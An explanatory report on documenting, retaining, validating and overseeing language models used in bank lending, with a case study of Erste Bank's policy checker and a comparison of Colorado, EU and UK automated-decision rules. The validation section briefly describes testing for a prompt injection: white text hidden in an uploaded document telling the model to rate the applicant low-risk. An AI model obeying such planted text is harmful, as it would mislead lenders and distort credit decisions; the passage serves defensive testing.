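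The Treasury Department published an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial firms in February 2026, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). The framework has 230 control objectives. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Lowenstein, 2026) predicts that examiners will use the Treasury framework as a checklist, asking where the bank has implemented each control and who owns it, and that narrative explanations won't be enough. This prediction is not a requirement, and a small bank with one document-reading tool would gain little from working through all 230 objectives.

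The three bank agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which the OCC's website still links among its main resources, covers vendor relationships from planning and due diligence through contracting and monitoring to termination. It isn't specific to AI, but it leaves the bank responsible for work it outsources. Due diligence is usually the hardest part with a language model, because the vendor may refuse to disclose its training data or let the bank inspect the model. The bank then has to rely more on its own tests and on contract terms.

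Mortgage lenders also answer to the companies that buy their loans, and both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have AI requirements. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac's guide has required lenders that use AI for its loans to have governance policies, assign responsibilities and monitor their systems. These requirements are contract terms, so they also bind nonbank lenders that bank examiners don't visit. Ignoring them can cost more than ignoring the agencies' guidance, because the two companies can make a lender buy back a loan that broke their rules, even if software caused the defect. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reports lawyers' view that mortgage brokers should also expect questions about AI.

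### What to keep in the model's file

None of these texts gives the owner of a language model a definitive list of documents, but a careful bank can build a file that would answer most of an examiner's questions. The entries below are for an invented bank whose model drafts credit memos for personal loans.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise applications of up to $50,000 for underwriters |
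| Forbidden uses | Recommending decisions; writing to applicants; opening SARs or investigators' notes |
| Versions | Exact model version, settings and prompt, with the dates each was in use |
| Data sources | Application form, payslips, bank statements and credit report, each labelled with its origin |
| Test sets | 600 past files, how the bank chose them and who wrote the correct answers |
| Discrimination results | Paired tests, outcomes by group, and the alternatives considered |
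| Faithfulness results | The measure chosen for refusal reasons, why, and how often reasons failed it |
| Human review | Memos reviewed, time spent, corrections and overrides, by reviewer |
| Vendor terms | Notice of updates, use of the bank's data, audit rights, access to old versions |
| Change log | What changed, who approved it and which tests they repeated |
| Incidents | What went wrong, whom it affected and how the bank corrected it |

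The **purpose** has to be narrow enough for someone to notice a breach. If the entry were "support lending", an underwriter could paste in a small-business application, or ask the model whether to approve a loan, without breaching it. The usage log will show whether staff do either. Wherever possible, the bank should also use permissions to block each forbidden use.

A supplier can update a model without changing its product name, so the bank should store the version number returned with each answer, along with the prompt and the documents the model received. If the supplier doesn't provide a version number, the bank can at least record the date and time. For an agent, the bank should also record which searches it ran and what it found, because its answer depends on them.

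The bank can test these records by choosing an applicant it refused eight months ago and asking an employee who never saw the case to reconstruct it. The employee should be able to find what the model received, what it wrote, what the underwriter changed and which reasons the applicant got. If the bank kept the memo but not the prompt, it will have trouble explaining why the memo left something out.

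**Data sources** include the records the system creates. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning. If any of these records draw on SARs or investigators' notes, the bank should keep those records in a separate, restricted file.

For **discrimination results**, the bank needs to keep not only the final, successful test but also the failures and the alternatives it rejected, which explain why it chose the current set-up. ECOA protects some self-tests from use in discrimination cases, but a lender can lose that protection if it voluntarily discloses the results, including to a government agency. A lawyer should therefore decide before the test whether its results go in the main file or in a privileged one.

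The most useful **vendor terms** are advance notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available, because the bank can't compare them once the supplier has switched one off. The contract should also state what the supplier may do with applicants' data. Austria's Erste Bank tested a language model on real corporate loan files. The owner of the platform it used guaranteed not to train models on the platform's inputs, and all processing took place in the European Union (Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*).

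The **change log** should include changes that look trivial. Suppose someone adds "be concise" to the prompt because underwriters complain that the memos are too long. The model might then leave out the hospital letter that explains two missed car payments, and applicants could be refused because of an edit that no one would call a new model. A useful entry would give the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the results of rerunning the tests.

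**Incidents** should include mistakes that a reviewer caught in time, since the next reviewer might miss them. If an update made the model skip the second page of some bank statements, the entry should list every application processed while the fault was present and what the bank did about the refusals, because fixing the software doesn't correct refusals already sent.

A bank doesn't need all this for every use. It might need only one page for a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the holiday policy, but it needs every item for a model that rates applicants.

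### How long to keep it

US law sets retention periods for applications and customer checks, and has no separate period for language models.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Consumer application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and the reasons | 25 months after the lender gives notice of its decision |
| The same for a business with revenue of $1 million or less | 12 months after notice |
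| The same for a larger business | 60 days after notice, or 12 months if it asks in time for reasons or for the lender to keep the records |
| Results of an ECOA self-test | 25 months after the test |
| Customer's identifying details | 5 years after the account closes |
| How the bank verified identity | 5 years after it makes the record |
| SAR and supporting documents | 5 years after filing |
| Sanctions records | 10 years |

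The first four periods come from Regulation B, and the next three from the Bank Secrecy Act rules. Under Regulation B, a lender that learns it is under investigation or being sued must keep the relevant records until the matter ends, even beyond the normal period.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep written or recorded information used in evaluating an application. It doesn't mention prompts or model outputs, but a memo that an underwriter relied on clearly qualifies, and so does a model's rating. Whether the prompt qualifies is less certain, since it is arguably part of the method and not information about the applicant, but storing it costs almost nothing.

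The official commentary lets a lender keep only the items it entered into a computer if it decides mechanically from those items alone. That works for a scorecard, because anyone with the inputs and the points table can recalculate the score. A language model may give a different answer to the same input, so the lender should store the output as well as the input.

Regulation B's minimum retention periods are also shorter than the five years that applicants generally have to sue under ECOA. A lender that deleted an application after 25 months could face a claim in the fourth year with no record of its model's inputs. Keeping the full decision record for at least five years would avoid this, but holding sensitive data for longer increases the harm if someone steals it. A lender can reduce that risk by restricting access once the loan decision is final.

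### Validating a system whose answers vary

A validator can test a scorecard by running each file once, but a language model's answers vary between runs, so a single run can't show which files it handles unreliably. If the model misreads a particular bank statement one time in ten, one run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The validator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

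Repeated runs can't replace different files, however. To estimate how often the model makes mistakes on applicants in general, the bank needs a random sample of applicants. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect test:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

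For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same figure. The limit rises quickly once errors appear in the test.

| Errors in 300 cases | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Running 30 files ten times each produces 300 outputs, but from only 30 applicants. Even if all 300 are correct, the model could still misread something in as many as 9.5% of all files. A sensible plan is to run several hundred files once to estimate the error rate, then run a smaller number of difficult ones many times to see how stable the answers are.

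Even a perfect result on 300 files can hide a problem with one kind of applicant. If 15 of the 300 have payslips in Spanish and the model reads all 15 correctly, the error rate for such applicants could still plausibly be as high as 18%. The bank should therefore add files for groups that are rare in the sample but that the model might treat differently, and report their results separately. A 1% limit may also be too loose for the decision, since a lender with 40,000 applications a year would be accepting up to 400 mistakes.

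Before running the test, the validator should decide what counts as an error, including whether to count a memo that leaves out an important fact.

The validator should next reword the prompt without changing its meaning, and change the order or layout of the documents. Suppose the model gives a different rating to 2% of files on a second run with the same prompt, but to 9% when "summarise any missed payments" becomes "describe any late or missed payments". Most of that variation comes from the wording, so the prompt is fragile. The bank can look for a prompt that gives similar results when slightly reworded, or stop using the model for that decision. The validator should also hide an instruction in an uploaded document, such as white text telling the model to describe the applicant as low-risk, because a dishonest applicant could do the same.

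**After a vendor update**, the bank should run the old and new versions on the same files and compare individual results as well as totals. In an invented example, the old version is right on 480 of 500 files and the new one on 482, because the update fixed 16 old mistakes but introduced 14 new ones. If 11 of those 14 involve self-employed applicants, the bank should hold back the update at least for self-employed applicants' files. It also has to repeat the discrimination and faithfulness tests, since an update that improves accuracy can still widen a gap between groups.

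Some model updates arrive without notice. The bank can detect them cheaply by running the same 50 files every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. It shouldn't use these files to judge accuracy, because developers will tend to adjust the prompt until those files come out right. It should test accuracy on files the developers have never seen, and replace those files from time to time.

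Live monitoring can catch problems that weren't in the test files. The bank could track how often the model reports missing information, how long its memos are and how often staff correct them. A sudden change in any of these is worth investigating, even when the average seems fine. Rare, serious mistakes need a separate check, because one wrongly refused applicant won't noticeably change an average. It also helps to agree in advance which results would make the bank suspend the model, because suspending it is harder once underwriters depend on it.

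### Erste Bank's policy checker

Voboril built and tested a language-model system at Erste Bank. The work shows how to validate such a model and how much evidence a small test can fail to provide. For each corporate loan, bank staff prepare a file that must comply with a 50-page lending policy. They must flag any policy exception, which is a permitted departure from the rules, such as a loan without the usual covenants (promises by the borrower, for example to keep its debts below a certain level). The system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for exceptions and violations that staff might have missed.

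The model first extracted the rules it could check against a loan file from the policy's 90 paragraphs. It then compared each file with each rule and gave a verdict with its evidence. Separating these steps makes the system much easier to document than giving the model the policy and the file together. An expert can read and correct the list of rules before anyone uses it, and the bank can tell whether a later mistake came from a badly extracted rule or a badly read file.

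Voboril ran the extraction five times. Each run produced between 34 and 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. She kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. This is good evidence that the first step was stable, but only a person reading the policy could find a rule that the model missed every time.

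She then tested the rules on 11 real loan files, making 396 checks.

| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

The 11 files contained 13 exceptions that the bank already knew about, and the model correctly marked 11 of them. In one miss, it recognised the exception but called the file compliant because the file already disclosed it. In the other, it failed to flag missing covenants because the file listed some from an earlier loan and the model couldn't match them to the right loan. The first miss is partly a dispute over definitions, so a validator should settle those beforehand. The second could matter in a real decision.

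The model also found real problems that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral and an empty section on environmental and social risks, which is a strong argument for using it as a second reader. But the expert examined only selected findings, and nobody checked all 290 compliant verdicts, so we don't know how many problems the model missed. Voboril didn't fully count the false alarms either. She describes the model as cautious and more likely to flag too much than too little, but a bank can't be sure of that without counts of both missed problems and false alarms.

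The sample is also small. The system found 11 of 13 exceptions (85%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 98%. The 396 checks don't narrow that interval much, because they come from only 11 files and several rules covered the same topic. All 11 files had known exceptions, so the test can't show how the system treats a file without exceptions. The extraction ran five times, but the paper reports only one run of the file checks, the step where varying answers would affect a borrower.

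A US bank's natural next step would be to have an expert check all 396 verdicts without seeing the model's answers, then rerun the checks several times. It could then add a few hundred files, including clean ones. The evidence justifies Voboril's conclusion that the prototype can support reviewers but not replace them.

Even in that role, the system would give reviewers a lot to read. It raised 106 findings on 11 files, or almost ten per file, and some were false. Reviewers who keep seeing false findings may stop opening the evidence.

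### When reviewers approve nearly everything

Having a person review every output is a good safeguard against a model's mistakes only if that person would notice them. Many banks would cite such review if an examiner asked about mistakes. In a classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students with a mostly reliable automated aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments showed that it was wrong. Students with no aid did better on the monitoring task. Loan officers have more training and more at stake, but they also have hundreds of files to review.

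A bank can detect the problem by comparing the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, with the model's error rate. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing 2,000 applicants, and validation has shown that about 4% of its recommendations are wrong. The bank should expect about 80 mistakes. If reviewers override 30 recommendations, they have caught at most 30 mistakes, and fewer if some of the overrides were themselves wrong, so at least 50 wrong recommendations probably became decisions.

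An override rate of 1.5% would look much better if the model were wrong only 1% of the time, so no single rate is right for every model. The overall rate can also hide large differences between reviewers. In this invented example, the bank has planted 20 mistakes in each reviewer's queue, using fake applicants.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
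| Overrides | 2 | 28 |
| Median time per file | 40 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Planted mistakes caught | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Reviewer A is approving almost everything without reading it. The bank effectively has an automatic system for half the applicants, and should document and test it as one. A's managers may have caused this by setting a target of 90 files a day, in which case retraining A won't help. Reviewer B catches most mistakes but misses a third, so even careful review doesn't make up for a weak model.

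For the same reason, a falling override rate could mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have learned to trust it too much. The bank can plant mistakes to find out which. If reviewers still catch them at the same rate, the model has probably improved. When a model only writes memos, there are no recommendations to override, so the bank can track corrections to the memos and how often underwriters open the original documents.

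High override rates bring a different risk, because they give staff room to discriminate. Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 Black applicants and 200 white applicants with similar finances, but underwriters approve six of the Black applicants and 18 of the white ones. The model could pass every paired test while the bank's final decisions favoured white applicants. Each override therefore needs a written reason, and the bank should compare overrides by group, as it does the model's recommendations.

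To make review more than a formality, reviewers can record their own view of a sample of files before they see the model's. They can also identify the document that supports the most important fact in each decision, which is difficult to do without opening it. Both steps take time, so a bank that adds them will save less than it projected in its original business case.

The OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the human on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. An employee watching a dashboard while a model refuses 500 people an hour lacks the time to read the files and, in many banks, permission to stop the system. An examiner could test this oversight by asking when the employee last stopped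 the system and what happened next.

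## Meeting the automated-decision laws of Colorado, the European Union and the United Kingdom

US federal law mainly entitles a loan applicant to the reasons for a decision. Colorado, the EU and the UK add rights to see the data, dispute the decision and have a person review it. A lender that keeps complete records for its examiners may still be unable to meet these requests. The three jurisdictions also apply these rights to different kinds of decision.

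In an invented example, a courier applies online for a personal loan of 10,000 in February 2027. Her employer pays her 1,500 every two weeks, or 39,000 a year, but the lender's language model treats each payslip as a month's pay and records her annual income as 18,000. The model scores her application 38 out of 100, and software refuses it because the score is below 50, without anyone at the lender opening her file.

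### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, lawmakers dropped the earlier act's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people what happened and let them challenge it.

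The act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including financial and lending services. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending, so the courier's rating clearly qualifies.

Credit memos are harder to classify. The act exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome. It probably doesn't cover a memo that only lists an applicant's debts, but it probably does cover one that adds "income appears unstable". This distinction is a poor guide to harm, because a plain summary can lead to a rejection through what it omits.

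Troutman Pepper Locke's *Colorado's New ADMT Act* points out that the new definition covers anything that "relates to" providing a loan, which is wider than the 2024 wording. Under a separate test for pricing, worse terms count only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the loan, or otherwise fundamentally alter it, so a rate a quarter of a percentage point higher probably doesn't qualify.

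The state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A lender that uses a model to choose which borrowers get a payment plan, or which overdue accounts go to a collection agency, must therefore make the same disclosures as one that uses a model to refuse loans. This will be the biggest change for many lenders. Regulation B generally doesn't treat action on a delinquent account as adverse action, so they have no federal notice to extend and must write a new one.

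The Colorado Department of Law published a draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) in August and revised it before adoption. The draft includes a sample letter telling a borrower that her card debt has gone to collections because of inferences from her location, credit score and payment history. It also includes a warning that its examples don't imply that such factors are lawful. Location is a familiar proxy for race, so a lender that copied the letter could give the borrower evidence of discrimination. Lenders should test a collections model for discrimination before they start explaining its decisions.

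The act doesn't cover checks for money laundering, sanctions or fraud, including identity verification for fraud prevention. Lenders also don't have to disclose anything that federal law forbids them to disclose, so suspicious activity reports stay confidential. But a bank that closes a current account because a model predicts overdrafts would have to give the customer a disclosure, even though federal law rarely requires banks to explain closures.

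### What a Colorado lender has to build

Before the model influences a decision, the lender must post a prominent notice where applicants will see it. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to send:

- a plain description of the decision and the model's role in it
- a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the applicant's rights and how to use them.

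A lender can put all this in its federal adverse-action notice and send one letter. Timing should rarely be a problem, since the federal deadline for a new application normally expires first. The August draft would have let lenders leave the model's role out of a combined notice, but the statute doesn't clearly allow that, and describing the role takes only one extra sentence.

The consumer lenders' trade body AFSA (2026) described the easiest route to compliance as pairing the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure. It said even this would require lenders to draft the disclosure, build it into their systems, coordinate with third parties and train staff.

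**Access to data** may be harder for lenders to provide than the denial letter. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan or a new account. Under the August draft, this meant providing every input about the person, plus any score, recommendation or inference, within 45 days and naming each source. A lender that gave the model an applicant's whole file would have to produce the whole file, which is a good reason to put less in the prompt.

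The courier can **correct** facts, but the act doesn't require a lender to correct opinions, predictions or scores. She can therefore dispute the income figure of 18,000 but not the rating of 38. Under the August draft, the lender would then have had to repeat the decision with the right income, which could have changed the rating anyway. With a language model, the lender would need to run both the original and corrected files many times, as it does when testing a stated reason.

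She can also ask for **human review**, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant and available primary evidence, and can't default to the model's output. The August draft went further and barred automated tools from assisting in the review. In one of its examples, a shop's card system refuses a customer whose credit score is below the threshold, and the reviewer confirms only that the system worked properly, without looking at the underlying evidence.

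That shortcut works for a fixed threshold. It would not have helped the courier, because her lender's software correctly applied its cut-off to a rating based on a misread payslip. Nobody can tell whether a language model "worked properly" on a file without checking the documents.

The adopted rules set out when a lender may decline a review, PYMNTS reports. Lenders have had little time to prepare, because news of the adopted rules came on 2 December, a month before the start date. AFSA warned that a review team with qualified staff and access to evidence "cannot responsibly be created in a matter of weeks". Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, had pressed for stronger rules at the October hearing.

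Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the lender gets 60 days to fix it, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period ends in 2030. The attorney general's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Such a statement doesn't bind anyone later, as Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Colorado also gets a new attorney general in January.

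Colorado requires a lender to keep compliance records for at least three years after each decision, longer than Regulation B's 25 months. In general, a contract clause is void if it tries to protect a lender or its vendor from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination under Colorado law, and courts divide fault between the two according to what each did.

### No exemption for banks, and the federal challenge

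The 2024 act would have treated banks as compliant if their regulators examined them under suitable AI guidance. The new act has no equivalent provision. It makes allowances for insurers and health-care providers, but AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) objects that financial services get no exemption.

Banks have a weak argument that Colorado's privacy law exempts them from the correction duty in the state's new automated-decision act. The privacy law exempts many financial institutions, and the new act, which routes corrections through that law, switches off some of its exceptions but not that one. However, the new act also grants the right to correction directly and contains provisions written specifically for creditors. National banks have a stronger argument under the National Bank Act, which displaces state laws that significantly interfere with their powers.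 In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide such cases by comparing them with earlier ones, so the outcome for a disclosure law is hard to predict.

The federal government has also tried to stop state AI laws in general. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. The effort can still succeed only through the courts or Congress. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and Colorado's legislature replaced it the next month. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026) notes that federal courts were reviewing the constitutional limits of state AI laws at the time.

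Lawmakers dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the part that federal officials had attacked most. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the date when the new obligations begin. A lender that waits for a court to relieve it of them is taking a real risk.

### The EU's AI Act and credit

Unlike Colorado's law, which focuses on the decision, the EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems as high-risk according to their use. One listed use is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Corporate loans aren't listed, so Erste Bank's policy checker would probably fall outside the list, but a system that assesses sole traders could be covered because they are natural persons.

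A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or a task that prepares for a human assessment. This exception never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person such as their economic situation or reliability. Rating the courier is therefore high-risk, but copying figures from payslips probably isn't. Writing a summary memo could be classified either way, much as in Colorado.

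The main duties fall on the **provider**, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. The provider must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make the system log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also assess the system's conformity before launch and monitor it afterwards.

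The **deployer**, who uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. For credit assessment, it must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. Banks can do some of this work, including much of the quality management, through the governance that banking law already requires.

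Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. A system in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a supplier's new model version counts as such a change, so a bank that replaces its model every few months shouldn't rely on the exemption.

### Who is the provider when a bank builds on someone else's model?

The bank, rather than the company behind the general-purpose model, is usually the maker of the credit tool, because it writes the prompt, connects the documents and sets the cut-off. The model company has separate duties, including giving documentation to those who build on its model.

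| Arrangement | Provider of the credit system |
|---|---|
| Bank uses a vendor's credit tool as sold | Vendor; the bank is only the deployer |
| Bank puts its own name on the vendor's tool | Bank, unless the contract allocates the duties otherwise |
| Bank substantially modifies the vendor's tool | Bank |
| Bank builds a tool on a general-purpose model for its own use | Bank |
| Bank adopts a general office assistant to rate applicants | Bank, because it has changed the intended purpose |

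Under the last row, a bank could unexpectedly take on a manufacturer's duties for a system it didn't build. This might happen if it bought an assistant for drafting emails and then let underwriters ask the assistant for risk ratings.

A bank in that position can't inspect most of what it has to vouch for. The act requires suitable training data, and suppliers of closed models rarely reveal theirs. For systems developed without training a model, the data rules cover only the test data. A bank that only writes prompts could argue that this limit applies to it because it trained nothing, but a supervisor could answer that the system depends on training, whoever did it. Either way, the bank's contract should oblige the supplier to share what the bank needs for its documentation. Under strict conditions, providers may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, whereas some US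 lenders estimate race from surnames.

### When is a score already a decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, regardless of what happens to the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It must usually also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

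In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, which would describe its method only in outline. Credit agencies had argued for years that they only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. The Court rejected this argument because it would leave a gap in protection, in which the agency would owe the woman nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

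*SCHUFA* involved two companies. When one bank both produces and uses a model's rating, the equivalent question is whether the underwriter who sees the rating really makes the decision. If she overrides 2 ratings in 1,000, the bank will struggle to show that she makes it, so its override records are legal evidence as well as a quality check. A vendor that sells ratings made by a language model is much closer to SCHUFA's position and should expect Article 22 to apply to it directly.

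The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned what the person is entitled to know. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

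That suggestion suits language models well. The lender can't state a formula, but it can rerun the courier's file with an income of 39,000 and report that the refusals mostly disappear. As with US notices, though, a lender could truthfully report a change that mattered a little and leave out one that mattered a lot. The words "actually applied" suggest that this would not be acceptable, but the Court didn't prescribe a method for choosing which changes to report.

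### The new right to a person in consumer credit

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, is simpler for applicants. They can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an applicant must tell them without delay and mention the automated processing and their right to a human assessment.

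The directive's term "involves" is much broader than the GDPR's "solely". It covers a rating that an underwriter considered carefully and, read literally, even a tool that copies income from payslips. The directive mainly covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. Each member state puts it into national law, so details will differ between countries.

It also bars lenders from basing the assessment on special categories of data, such as health or religion, and from using social networks as a source. Bank statements contain clues to both health and religion, such as pharmacy payments and donations to a mosque, so a lender should remove such entries before giving the statements to the model. A hospital letter that explains missed payments is harder to handle, because its health data would help the applicant. A cautious lender might have an employee record "temporary loss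 of income, now resolved" and keep the letter out of the prompt.

### Accepting and refusing customers under the EU's money-laundering rules

From 10 July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will allow firms to use AI to make automated decisions on three conditions. First, the system may process only data the firm obtained through its customer due diligence. Second, a decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how closely the firm checks them, needs "meaningful human intervention". Third, the customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

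Read literally, the second condition covers acceptances too. A bank that opens 3,000 accounts a day without human review would need to involve a person in each decision, so it could no longer open accounts instantly. Supervisors might accept a system in which staff set the criteria, handle doubtful cases and check samples, but a bank can't count on this because the text refers to *any* decision of this kind.

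Closing a monitoring alert isn't on the list, so a model could apparently dismiss an alert on its own, but it couldn't on its own lower the customer's risk level and reduce the checks that follow. Many systems do both in one step, and European banks will have to separate them. The first condition also rules out giving the model marketing profiles or other unrelated data the bank holds.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) consulted in 2026 on draft standards for customer due diligence. The mandate for these standards covers the information firms collect, the sources they may rely on and the use of electronic identification, but not what makes human intervention meaningful. Until someone defines that, the sensible benchmark is a reviewer who examines the evidence and can overrule the model.

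### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which have been in force since February 2026. A lender no longer has to rely on a contract, consent or specific legal authority to let software make significant decisions alone. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

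The stricter approach still applies to special-category data. If a fully automated decision relies even partly on health or religious data, the lender generally needs explicit consent or a basis in law. This affects language models that read whole bank statements more than it affects scorecards.

These protections apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The statute doesn't define the phrase, but it requires firms to consider how far the decision came from profiling. UK lenders therefore have a strong incentive to put an underwriter in the process, because the protections don't apply if the underwriter's involvement is meaningful. The two EU Court of Justice judgments came after Brexit, so UK courts may take them into account but don't have to follow them.

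Unlike US lenders, UK lenders have no general duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. If they refuse an applicant because of information from a credit reference agency, they must tell her so and name the agency. To learn more, she can request her data, which the lender must usually provide within a month.

UK discrimination law is much stricter than the current US reading of ECOA. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice is unlawful, regardless of intent, if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and isn't a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Financial services have a broad exception for age, but a lender that uses age to assess risk must base that assessment on relevant information from a reasonable source.

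The Supreme Court's ruling in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) makes the legal test easier to use against an opaque model. Older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion assessment less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Court held that they didn't have to explain the gap. Someone challenging a language model would likewise need to show that a gap exists and that she was among those disadvantaged, but not which words caused the gap. The lender would then have to justify the practice.

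The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lenders, has said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, mainly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. Firms can therefore choose their own methods, but they are unsure what will satisfy the FCA. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

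A bank must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a payment account opened since 28 April 2026. There are exceptions for suspected serious crime, and tipping off a customer about a money-laundering report remains an offence.

### The courier's refusal in each place

In Colorado, the courier gets a letter that gives the principal reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That accurately describes the factor the model used, but it is wrong about her. With only the federal notice, she might assume that couriers don't earn enough and give up. From the Colorado part of the letter, she learns that an automated system made the decision and how to see her data. She finds her income recorded as 18,000 and sends in the payslips again, and the lender corrects the figure and reconsiders her application.

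In an EU country, the lender has to tell her in the refusal that the assessment was automated and that she has a right to have a person review it. If she asks for a review, an employee who opens her payslips should quickly spot the mistake. If the employee only rereads the model's summary, the applicant can use the GDPR to demand an explanation and a copy of her data. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, she could also rely on that Act's right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already give her one.

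A British lender must also tell the applicant about the automated decision and let her contest it, but its letter needn't mention her income. She may have to request her data before she knows what to contest.

| | Colorado | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her rights depend on | A model that materially influenced the decision | Automated processing in the credit assessment | No meaningful human involvement |
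| Reasons | Specific reasons, under federal law | Clear explanation on request | Information about the decision; more through a data request |
| Human review | If commercially reasonable | On request | On request |
| If the lender ignores her | Complaint to the attorney general | Complaint to a regulator, or court | Regulator, Financial Ombudsman Service or court |

Suppose an underwriter had spent 20 seconds looking at the rating of 38 and reading the model's summary, then clicked "refuse". Colorado's act would still apply because the rating influenced her, and the EU's consumer credit rules would apply too. In Britain, the lender would say that a person made the decision. The courier could reply that 20 seconds and one click aren't meaningful involvement, and the lender would need records to prove otherwise.

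If the model had produced only a summary with the wrong income, and no rating, she would probably lose Colorado's protections too, even though the mistake and the refusal would be the same. The EU directive would probably still help her. A lender that operates in all three places could avoid having to make these distinctions by offering every refused applicant their data and a proper second look, whatever the model's role. That would cost more, but it would also uncover misread payslips that had gone unnoticed.

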